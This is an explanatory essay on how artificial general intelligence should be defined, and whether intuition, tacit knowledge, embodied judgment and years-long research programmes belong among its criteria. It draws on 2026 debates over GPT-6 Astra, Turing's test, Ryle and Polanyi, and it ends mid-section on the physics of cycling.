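# Whether intuition, embodied judgment and long research programmes should count as criteria for general intelligence

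## What is being asked, and what the terms mean

General intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to do well on many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, and a machine that has it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Human beings are the usual standard of comparison. Researchers disagree about what else a system must be able to do to count as AGI. They particularly dispute whether it needs the intuition and unspoken know-how of experts, judgment that depends on having a body, or the ability to carry a research programme through for years. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because only one of them requires these abilities.

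### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. "I think we're there," he said, though he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on X that Astra had reached AGI after training on 100,000 of his company's chips (Fortune, 2026). The AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold of evidence in either.

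In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" for which people have their own definitions. He guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. OpenAI has published definitions, including one in its charter, but Brockman left the choice of definition to his listeners.

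Both men had been more specific earlier in the year. Brockman had put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, and he described the goal as a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer. Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI already existed. He had in mind an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. This concedes a lot, because building a company like Nvidia takes decades of connected work under changing aims, which is close to the research-programme requirement. Huang later described the milestone as senseless on an earnings call, TechSpot noted.

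The critics mostly agreed that Astra fell short, but they disagreed about how. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and proposed his own ten-point list, of which he thought Astra met one or two points. The list goes back to a bet between Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. On launch day, Marcus (2026) had raised a different worry in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, that the model's impressive abilities might not hold up in open-ended tasks in the real world. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. According to Musser's *AI labs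 are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models consume, and Ben Goertzel finds a creative spark lacking.

A machine could meet Walsh's eight-year-old standard but fail Marcus's list, or pass the list but still fall short of Bach's standard because it had first read the whole internet. People also disagree about whether the bar has moved too high. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's reply to Marcus, objects that several of his ten requirements look more like superintelligence (ability well beyond the human level) than AGI.

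Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. These possible incentives are fair reasons to want a definition before accepting a claim that AGI has been achieved, but they don't show that the claim is false.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in place of human intelligence in industry or war. Few people noticed at first, but the term caught on in the early 2000s, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested it to Goertzel as the title for a collection of papers. Researchers who wanted to build "real thinking machines",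 as Goertzel described them to Musser, adopted the name for a project that most of their colleagues thought eccentric. They did not treat human ability as the end goal, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

The early definitions stressed breadth and adaptability. In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, without mentioning bodies, professions or humans. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI and other companies adopted the term AGI in the 2010s, at first as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and eventually surpass people, and later for marketing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

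Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that later definitions weakened the term. They say some people redefined AGI as the ability to do a large share of paid work and others as high scores on standard tests, and that both groups dropped the original point, which was the ability to adapt to new situations. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the term has instead become more demanding. He complains to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, though level and generality are separate dimensions. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but already general. By that standard AGI arrived some years ago, as he and Peter Norvig said in a 2023 essay.

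So appealing to the original meaning doesn't settle much. Both camps cite generality, but they seem to disagree about how reliable a system has to be across all those environments before its breadth counts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) uses the term "illusion of consensus" for the general problem of a shared word hiding differences in its users' goals.

### Three disputed abilities

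A nurse looks at a patient and senses that he is getting worse, although his pulse, temperature and blood pressure are normal. She calls the doctor but cannot list the signs behind her concern. Her judgment is an *intuition* because she reached it quickly and without steps she can report. It draws on *tacit knowledge*, which people show in what they can do but do not, or cannot, put into words.

*Embodied judgment* is judgment that a person exercises, or learned to exercise, by perceiving and acting with a body. *Embodiment* is having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. For example, a carpenter picks up a board, flexes it, runs a thumb along the grain and puts it back because it will split. The definition covers two possibilities. The carpenter may still need hands to judge the board, or may have needed them only during the apprenticeship and might now be able to judge it from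 a good photograph.

A *research programme* is a connected series of investigations, pursued for years, in which the investigator chooses and revises the questions. For example, a biologist might spend ten years studying how a flatworm regrows its head. After her early experiments fail, she works out that her question rested on a false assumption, so she asks a different question and builds a new method to answer it. A ten-year survey that follows a fixed plan is not a research programme in this sense, because the investigator does not revise its questions.

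The three abilities overlap, since the carpenter's knowledge is partly tacit and the biologist will drop some hypotheses on a hunch. But one can occur without another. A chess master's intuition involves no sense of touch, and a physiotherapist may be able to say exactly what she is feeling for with her fingers. Evidence that machines have one of these abilities is therefore weak evidence that they have the others.

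### Criterion, indicator, route and product

An ability can be a *criterion* of general intelligence, an *indicator* of it, a *route* to it or a *product* of it. Fluency in Italian is a simpler case that shows the differences. Following an ordinary conversation is a criterion of fluency, because nobody who fails at it is fluent, whereas a person can be fluent without the other three. A good accent is an indicator, because it is evidence of fluency, though many fluent speakers lack one. A childhood in Naples is a route by which fluency develops. A published translation of a novel is a product, which fluency makes possible when a person also has the time, a publisher and the wish to do it.

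Each of the three disputed abilities could play any of these roles.

| Ability | As criterion | As indicator | As route | As product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition and tacit knowledge | A system without quick, unspoken judgment is not generally intelligent, however good its reasoning | Sound snap judgments in unfamiliar cases suggest broad competence | Know-how that learners absorb from examples gives later reasoning its material | Long practice and explicit reasoning settle into quick judgment |
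| Embodied judgment | A system that cannot judge by sensing and acting lacks part of general intelligence | Skilful handling of strange objects suggests a wide grasp of the world | Children learn what "heavy" means by lifting things | A generally intelligent system learns to use whatever body it gets |
| Research programmes | A system that cannot choose and revise questions for years is not generally intelligent | A completed programme is strong evidence, though most people never run one | Years of correcting one's own mistakes build general judgment | General intelligence yields programmes when it has time, money and colleagues |

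Many arguments, including the case for a body, start in one column and finish in another. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) summarises two claims on which the roboticist Rodney Brooks based his work: that intelligence is situated in the world and not in theorems, and that intelligent behaviour develops out of an agent's interaction with its environment. The first claim, if right, could make a body a criterion. The second concerns the route to intelligence. Someone can accept that children need to handle things to learn, and still think that a machine might get the same understanding from text, video or a copy of another machine's memory. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took the opposite side in 1976, with the hypothesis that a physical system for manipulating symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If such a system is sufficient, having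 hands is not a criterion, whatever part hands play in human childhood.

Language illustrates the difference between a criterion for intelligence and a route to it. Musser points out that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Language is therefore not a criterion for those abilities, but these people had language before the injury, and it may have helped them acquire the abilities. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models do acquire their abilities through language, because predicting text well requires knowledge of the world and people can ask the model for an open-ended range of things. There may therefore be routes to general intelligence other than the human one.

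The same confusion also leads people to dismiss relevant evidence. Most people never run a ten-year research programme, which is a good reason to doubt that running one is a criterion for general intelligence, at least if ordinary people count as generally intelligent. But a machine that does run one may still be showing evidence of general intelligence and shouldn't be ignored.

### Turning a concept into a test

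To *operationalise* a concept is to turn it into a procedure that yields a result others can repeat. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman credits Alan Turing with doing this for intelligence in 1950. By his account, Turing thought "intelligent" was too poorly defined to argue about, and proposed asking instead whether a person could tell a machine's conversation from a human's.

Finding one's way around a building is a simpler case, and Lassiter and Bent describe a standard score for it. Testers put a robot or simulated agent at a starting point and give it a goal to reach. If it never arrives, it scores zero for that trial. If it arrives, its score is the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path it took, so travelling 20 metres when the shortest path was 10 scores 0.5. The final score is the average over all trials.

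Anyone can repeat that procedure, but this does not show that it measures the ability to find one's way. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. An agent that had memorised a building's floor plan would score a perfect 1 there but might get lost in the building next door. Testers guard against this by using buildings the agent has never seen. Even then, the score penalises a sensible detour around a wet floor.

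The same gap is much wider in tests of general intelligence. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle worlds, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the world. Walsh thinks the test captures fluid intelligence (roughly, solving new problems without relying on stored knowledge) and leaves out much else. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney goes further, arguing in Information Age that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", because it has no stable definition against which to validate a test. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, considers Turing-style tests circular because engineers build language models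 to produce the same outward signs of intelligence that the tests treat as proof.

For the three disputed abilities, tests that are easier to repeat tend to be less valid. A one-week research exercise is easy to repeat but may be weak evidence of the ability to carry out a ten-year programme. A ten-year test would be far more convincing, but nobody could run it often. Still, an ability shouldn't be dropped from the criteria just because it is hard to measure.

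Whether a machine has conscious experience is a different question from whether it is generally intelligent. A system might do well at every kind of problem without feeling anything, and an animal that feels a great deal might be able to solve only a few kinds of problem.

### Four views

The dispute over the three abilities has produced four main positions. The first is that cognitive abilities are enough and a body is optional. Chen and colleagues, in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that Salvaggio quotes, define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". The second, which follows Brooks, is that intelligence needs a body and practice in the world. The third is that intelligence should be measured by the ability to learn. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and his co-authors, whose paper is covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept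 with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, would drop the term AGI and judge systems by how fast they adapt to new tasks. The fourth is that the standard should be the best that humans have achieved, which would include the biologist's ten years and much rarer feats.

The Decoder reproduces a map from LeCun's paper that sorts definitions of AGI by whether they emphasize learning or doing, and by how wide a range of tasks they cover, from every possible problem down to paid work. The four positions differ on both. They also differ on whether the tasks should include physical skill, and on which people an AI must match: an ordinary adult, a trained professional, or the few people who have changed a science.

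## The view that cognitive abilities are enough

Alan Turing proposed testing machines by text so that physical abilities would not affect the result. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wrote that typed questions and answers draw a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. The judge cannot see or touch whoever is answering, so a machine loses nothing by having no face or hands. Turing thought it would be unfair to mark a machine down for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

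Turing's test separates intellectual from physical abilities, but it cannot show that intellect develops without a body, and Turing left that question open. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" ends by suggesting that work on a thinking machine could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or with giving the machine good sense organs and teaching it English as one would teach a child. Turing recommended trying both. He therefore treated a body as a possible route to intelligence but not as a criterion for it.

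Erika Johnson reports for the University of California that in March 2025, judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people for human. Anyone who thinks such a machine lacks general intelligence has to explain what part of intelligence a typed conversation doesn't test.

### An argument from ordinary people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, they say they think this definition leaves out nothing essential. It requires both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical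 reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains and not just producing something that looks right. They use clear cases to show how much is enough: a human has enough of both, and a pocket calculator does not.

The rest of the argument compares machines with individual people. Nobody knows everything or can do every kind of intellectual work, so perfection and universal mastery cannot be criteria. A human-like brain cannot be one either, because intelligence might arise in other kinds of systems. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the four also point out that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining their brains, and they want machines to be judged the same way.

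They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first, which they call Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in an olympiad, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They claim that the best language models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026, and they don't treat the third as necessary for general intelligence because so few humans reach it.

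This is a good reason to leave exceptional research out of the definition, but not necessarily long, self-correcting effort. Many adults raise a child, run a farm or keep a small business going for twenty years, and they revise their aims as they go. A standard based on ordinary people may therefore include this kind of effort.

A research programme also needs someone to choose the questions. Chen and colleagues grant that current models do not set their own goals, and that even coding agents usually start work at a user's request. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor objects that the comparison fails for general intelligence. In an unfamiliar, open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent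 system has to work out for itself what is worth doing. Another contributor replies that some models already set subgoals, notice dead ends and go back to try something else. He suspects that companies avoid more independent goal-setting because unpredictable goals would be dangerous in a product.

The Oracle shows that something can be intelligent while it waits for a question, but not that a system could be generally intelligent if it couldn't recognize a bad question. Setting subgoals would cover the new method the flatworm biologist builds, though perhaps not her discovery that she had been asking the wrong question.

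### The alien, the vat and Stephen Hawking

Chen and colleagues give three cases against requiring a body for general intelligence. People would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and talked to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence, and that critics who demand a body apply a human-centred bias only to AI.

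Hawking's case shows that a person can lose most voluntary movement and remain generally intelligent. But he could still see and hear, and he had grown up with working hands, so his case is little evidence about a system that never sensed or handled anything. The brain in the vat has the same weakness if it once had a body. If it never had a body or received any signals, it is much less obvious that it would be intelligent. The alien is the best of the three cases, because we would judge it by its answers before we knew anything about its past. That suggests having a body is not part of what people mean by intelligence, though the alien might still have needed one to learn what it knows.

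Two philosophers replying at Daily Nous found the passage weak. Daniel Story pointed out that the four define AGI by what humans can do, then call it bias when a critic brings up something humans do with their bodies. If motor control is one of our core cognitive abilities, the alien is intelligent but does not have AGI as the four define it.

The best reply is that the definition says "almost all" cognitive tasks, and that the clear cases of general intelligence, which include paralysed people, were always meant to fix the threshold. An ability that many generally intelligent people lack can't be a condition of general intelligence. But this reply depends on what "cognitive" means, and Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, complains that the four never explain it. If a cognitive task is just one that takes intelligence, the definition is circular, and nobody could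 use it to decide whether a carpenter is doing something cognitive when she flexes a board and puts it back. It looks cognitive to me in the ordinary sense, since she is gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion from it.

Will Conner objects that the charge of bias is mistaken. He says that no serious expert thinks intelligence requires a *human* body, and that many consider some molluscs intelligent. In his account, they think it requires the ability to receive feedback from an environment and adapt to it. That requirement is much more plausible, but something without a body could meet it. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line is getting feedback and adapting to it. Conner could answer that a computer's error messages are tidier than anything a carpenter or a mollusc has to deal with. That would be a reason to test machines in messier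 surroundings, some of which could be simulated.

### Look-up tables and known mechanisms

Other critics object to judging intelligence by performance at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that lists every possible typed conversation along with a sensible next reply. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that performance cannot define intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its answers.

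No one could build the lookup table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of those strings are nonsense, but the sensible ones would still be far too many to store. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because his objection concerns what intelligence is, not what engineers can build.

He is right about the definition. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that performance is good *evidence* of intelligence. Since no real system can store all the answers, one that copes with new questions must be working at least some of them out. A contributor to Leiter Reports adds that language models can pick up new patterns from examples in a prompt, and that researchers have found parts of the networks that carry out identifiable procedures. Maudlin responds that language models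 prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

The lookup table objection doesn't support requiring a body either, because if it works, it also works against tests of bodily skill. A second table could pair every possible history of camera images and touch signals with a movement of a robot's arm. The robot would handle boards as well as any carpenter and would be just as mindless as the first table.

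Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that only the human mind is a black box. He argues that engineers built the models and know their operating principle, the statistical prediction of the next piece of text, which explains the models' behaviour without reference to intelligence. To establish AGI, he thinks, someone would have to show that this mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

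It is hard to see how anything could pass that test. Explaining every human remark by the firing of neurons would not show that people are unintelligent. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict the next word is far from knowing what the trained network computes, just as natural selection explains why there are brains but not how a brain does algebra. One of the four, Leon Bergen, makes a similar admission in Johnson's account: "we do not understand why we were successful."

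Feser would not be persuaded by any of this, because he thinks computers only simulate thought, as a stage magician simulates magic. But he defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He regards mathematics and science as consequences of intelligence, not its essence. So even a harsh critic of the claim that AI is intelligent leaves bodily skill and scientific achievement out of the definition.

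### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI often say that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria shift as AI systems master tasks that people once thought needed human intelligence. Mikhail Belkin, one of the San Diego four, attributes some of the resistance to emotion, because the claim that machines have general intelligence threatens the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent.

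Critics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse those who think cognitive abilities are enough of lowering the standard for general intelligence, as does the preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*.

Early definitions give each side some support. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which requires "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. Sceptics who demand autonomy today are therefore repeating an old requirement, which Chen and colleagues have dropped. The same definition mentions neither bodies nor great discoveries, so people who now say that AGI must make discoveries like Einstein's are asking for more than those who popularised the term did. The demand for a body arose separately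 and earlier in robotics, where Rodney Brooks was making it in the 1980s.

Changing a standard can also be right. People once thought that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Chess programs showed that it did not, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test. Changing a standard becomes suspicious when a critic never says in advance what result would be convincing.

### Levels of AGI

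Formal frameworks are partly meant to fix the criteria before the results come in. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes the grid's two axes as performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. A "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT one level lower, at "emerging".

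The first principle of this view is to judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it. Consciousness and human-like thinking are therefore not criteria, and neither is intuition as a process. If a machine warns that a patient is getting worse, the warning should be judged by whether it is correct and comes in time, regardless of whether the machine reached it by quick recognition or long calculation.

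Another principle from Morris and colleagues is that physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for AGI. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also allow that a system might need a body to acquire some knowledge of the world, in which case the body would be a means of achieving AGI rather than a criterion for it.

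*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes the exclusion of physical tasks as mysterious. Morris and colleagues prefer outcomes to processes because outcomes are easier to operationalise, but the outcomes of physical tasks are easy to operationalise too, since anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt. The critique concludes that putting the mental above the physical is a value judgment. That is true, but so is every decision about what to include in a definition, and this one has a respectable reason, which is that some people are intelligent but cannot move. Morris and colleagues also mention that robots lag behind chatbots. That would be a poor reason to exclude physical tasks, because a definition that leaves out whatever machines do badly will very quickly make them look general.

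### Ten domains and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To score AI systems against this definition, they adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists based on about a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

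| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
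| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding false claims | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and mentally rotating shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgment | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time, simple sums | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has since released stronger models, so GPT-5's total score of 57 shows where models stood in 2025. Its scores on individual abilities are more interesting than the total. It got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which would be startling in a person.

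*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological model settles less than it appears to. Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains and how to add them up. They also don't say whether performing when prompted is enough.

Two of the three disputed abilities barely appear in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. They set aside specialist, economically valuable know-how, which excludes much of experts' tacit knowledge. Planning is worth a single point, and its sample question is to plan a fourteen-day trip to three European cities. The sample memory questions cover yesterday or last weekend. The test doesn't measure long research directly, but the zero for memory storage is relevant to it, because a system that cannot keep what it learned last month will struggle to run a ten-year programme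 unless good notes make up for this.

### What the score leaves out

The psychological model is broader than the version Hendrycks and colleagues used. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the sixteen broad abilities that Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the model, set out when he combined two earlier theories. They include psychomotor ability (controlling movements), tactile ability (judging by touch), kinaesthetic ability (sensing the position and movement of one's own body) and smell. The paper also counts six physical or sensory domains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out. McGrew is one of their co-authors, so the omission was deliberate.

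Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is convincing for strength and steadiness of movement, since a robot with better motors lifts more without thinking any better. It is less convincing for touch. Working out from pressure and vibration that a board will split means interpreting signals, just as recognising a face does, and they give visual processing ten points. They also give marks for the quality of a synthetic voice, simple reaction time and moving a pointer on a screen, all of which depend partly on equipment.

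Adding touch or removing hearing would restore consistency. Removing hearing has some merit, because a deaf professor would lose most of the auditory points and score below 100, although nobody doubts that she is generally intelligent. Any fixed list of senses seems to be the wrong kind of criterion.

Leaving out sensorimotor ability makes a large difference to the score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological model but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total score for generality. Under that rule, a system with 57% on the cognitive half and zero on the sensorimotor half would score 28.5% overall.

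### What the general factor shows

The top level of McGrew's scheme is a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*. This factor may seem to be what a definition of general intelligence should capture, and bodily skill, which is lower in the scheme, may seem optional.

The evidence for *g* is that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on others. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is λ*g* + *e*, where *g* is the person's level on the common factor, λ (the test's *loading*) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is everything else. If the *e* terms for two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, give a correlation of 0.56. Psychologists estimate the loadings from the correlations they observe.

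*g* summarises how people differ, so it is useful for predicting a person's performance on one test from their performance on another. But it doesn't prove that the brain has a single mechanism for intelligence. Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016 that test scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's short reply to Chen and colleagues, also warns against treating intelligence as one sort of thing, and calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities".

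*g* also cannot show that bodily skill is irrelevant. An ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree varies little between people, so it contributes almost nothing to the correlations between test scores. Picking up a cup without crushing it, which nearly every adult can do, could be a huge intellectual achievement and still not show up in the statistics of human test scores.

The correlations between abilities may not hold for machines either. We can infer a lot about a person from a few hard questions or a short conversation because we know how human abilities are correlated. Someone who wins a mathematics olympiad, for example, can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes language models that beat humans on advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary problems, or at reworded versions of questions they had answered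 correctly. This is the strongest evidence against Chen and colleagues' rule of judging machines exactly as we judge people, because testers have to check far more of a machine's abilities directly.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 framework

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Shane Legg, propose a framework for testing AI systems that divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem-solving and social cognition. Like Morris and colleagues in 2023, they assess what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. They propose testing the system on many tasks it has not seen before, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plotting where the system falls in the human range on each faculty.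 They illustrate this with invented profiles and give no scores for real models.

Burnell and colleagues do not treat expert intuition as a separate faculty. They say that automatic pattern-matching would not normally count as reasoning, but they list specialist knowledge under memory and the learning of skills through practice under learning. Some of what a nurse or carpenter knows could fall under those two faculties.

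They treat the body differently from the 2023 paper. They list motor control, of a living body or a robot, among the abilities under generation, and they say that a system which lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. On a strict reading, a clumsy machine might fail. The result depends largely on how testers combine the tasks, because excellent text scores could hide poor movement scores in an average. They mention touch and smell only briefly, saying that nobody yet knows how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. That is a more candid reason for leaving them out than the claim that they belong to the sensors.

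The human comparison is also more demanding than it looks. One sample profile shows a system above the human median on all ten faculties. About one person in a thousand would achieve that if the faculties were unrelated, and one in eleven if every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve. Most ordinary adults, whose intelligence was supposed to set the standard, would fall below the median on at least one faculty.

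## The view that intelligence needs a body and practice

Burnell, Hendrycks and their colleagues had to decide how much physical ability to include in a test of intelligence. Philosophers and roboticists in an older tradition object to separating the mind from the body. They hold that people become intelligent by doing things, and that much of this intelligence never takes the form of facts or rules.

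The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean three different things:

- The *development thesis* is that a system needs a body to become intelligent, though it might manage without one afterwards.
- The *machinery thesis* is that the body does part of the thinking, so a system without one lacks part of a mind.
- The *skill thesis* is that bodily skill is one of the abilities a test of general intelligence should cover.

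According to the development thesis, the carpenter needed hands during her apprenticeship. According to the machinery thesis, flexing the board with her fingers is part of her thinking. According to the skill thesis, an examiner's assessment should include how well she judges boards by hand. Only the machinery and skill theses make something bodily a criterion for intelligence, since the development thesis makes the body a way of acquiring it.

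### Ryle on knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) attacked the belief that people act intelligently only by first considering some truth or rule about what to do. His main argument is that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since a chess player may recall a helpful maxim or a useless one. If every intelligent act got its intelligence from an earlier act of considering, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concludes that some acts are intelligent because of the way people do them, with no separate act of thought behind them.

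Applying a rule raises the same problem. Ryle imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but still plays stupidly, because he can't see which ones fit the position or how to apply them there. He could also misapply any further rule about when to use them. Ryle draws the same lesson from Lewis Carroll's puzzle about a pupil who accepts an argument's premises but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that too but still can't see that the conclusion follows, because he lacks skill in reasoning rather than information.

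Ryle thinks skill comes before the rules that describe it. People reasoned soundly before Aristotle wrote down the principles of logic, and cooks made good omelettes before anyone published a recipe.

The argument doesn't rule out a machine that has rules stored inside it and still knows how to do things. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, applies the argument to an instruction manual, which is useless to someone who doesn't know what a screwdriver is for, and concludes only that people can exercise some skills without instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns against turning Ryle's attack on inner acts into an attack on the view that inner mental states explain intelligent behaviour. A computer doesn't need a rule for applying its rules, because its circuits carry out each instruction.

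Ryle might answer that such a machine resembles a circus seal, which trainers can drill to perform tricks blindly. He contrasts the seal with an army recruit who learns to read maps, judge his own performance and correct his mistakes. This capacity for self-correction is a useful standard for machines, but a system could have it without a body.

Ryle's examples of know-how include cooking and fighting battles, but also arguing, joking and playing chess. This gives some support to the skill thesis, because anyone who counts arguing as intelligent and cooking as merely physical has to explain the difference. Ryle doesn't support the machinery thesis. He also thinks people can learn a method only through exercises and correction, which makes practice necessary for development but doesn't require it to be bodily.

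### Polanyi on knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the term "tacit knowledge". Fjelland (2020) retells two of Polanyi's examples in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. Swimmers stay afloat by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, though few of them know it. Cyclists stay upright by turning the handlebars in the direction they are falling, so they ride in a series of small curves.

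For a given lean, the sharpness of the cyclist's curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. In simplified form, the radius of the curve is *r* = *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*), where *v* is the speed, *θ* the angle of lean and *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 10 metres at 3 metres per second and about 42 metres at 6 metres per second. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it wouldn't make anyone a better rider.

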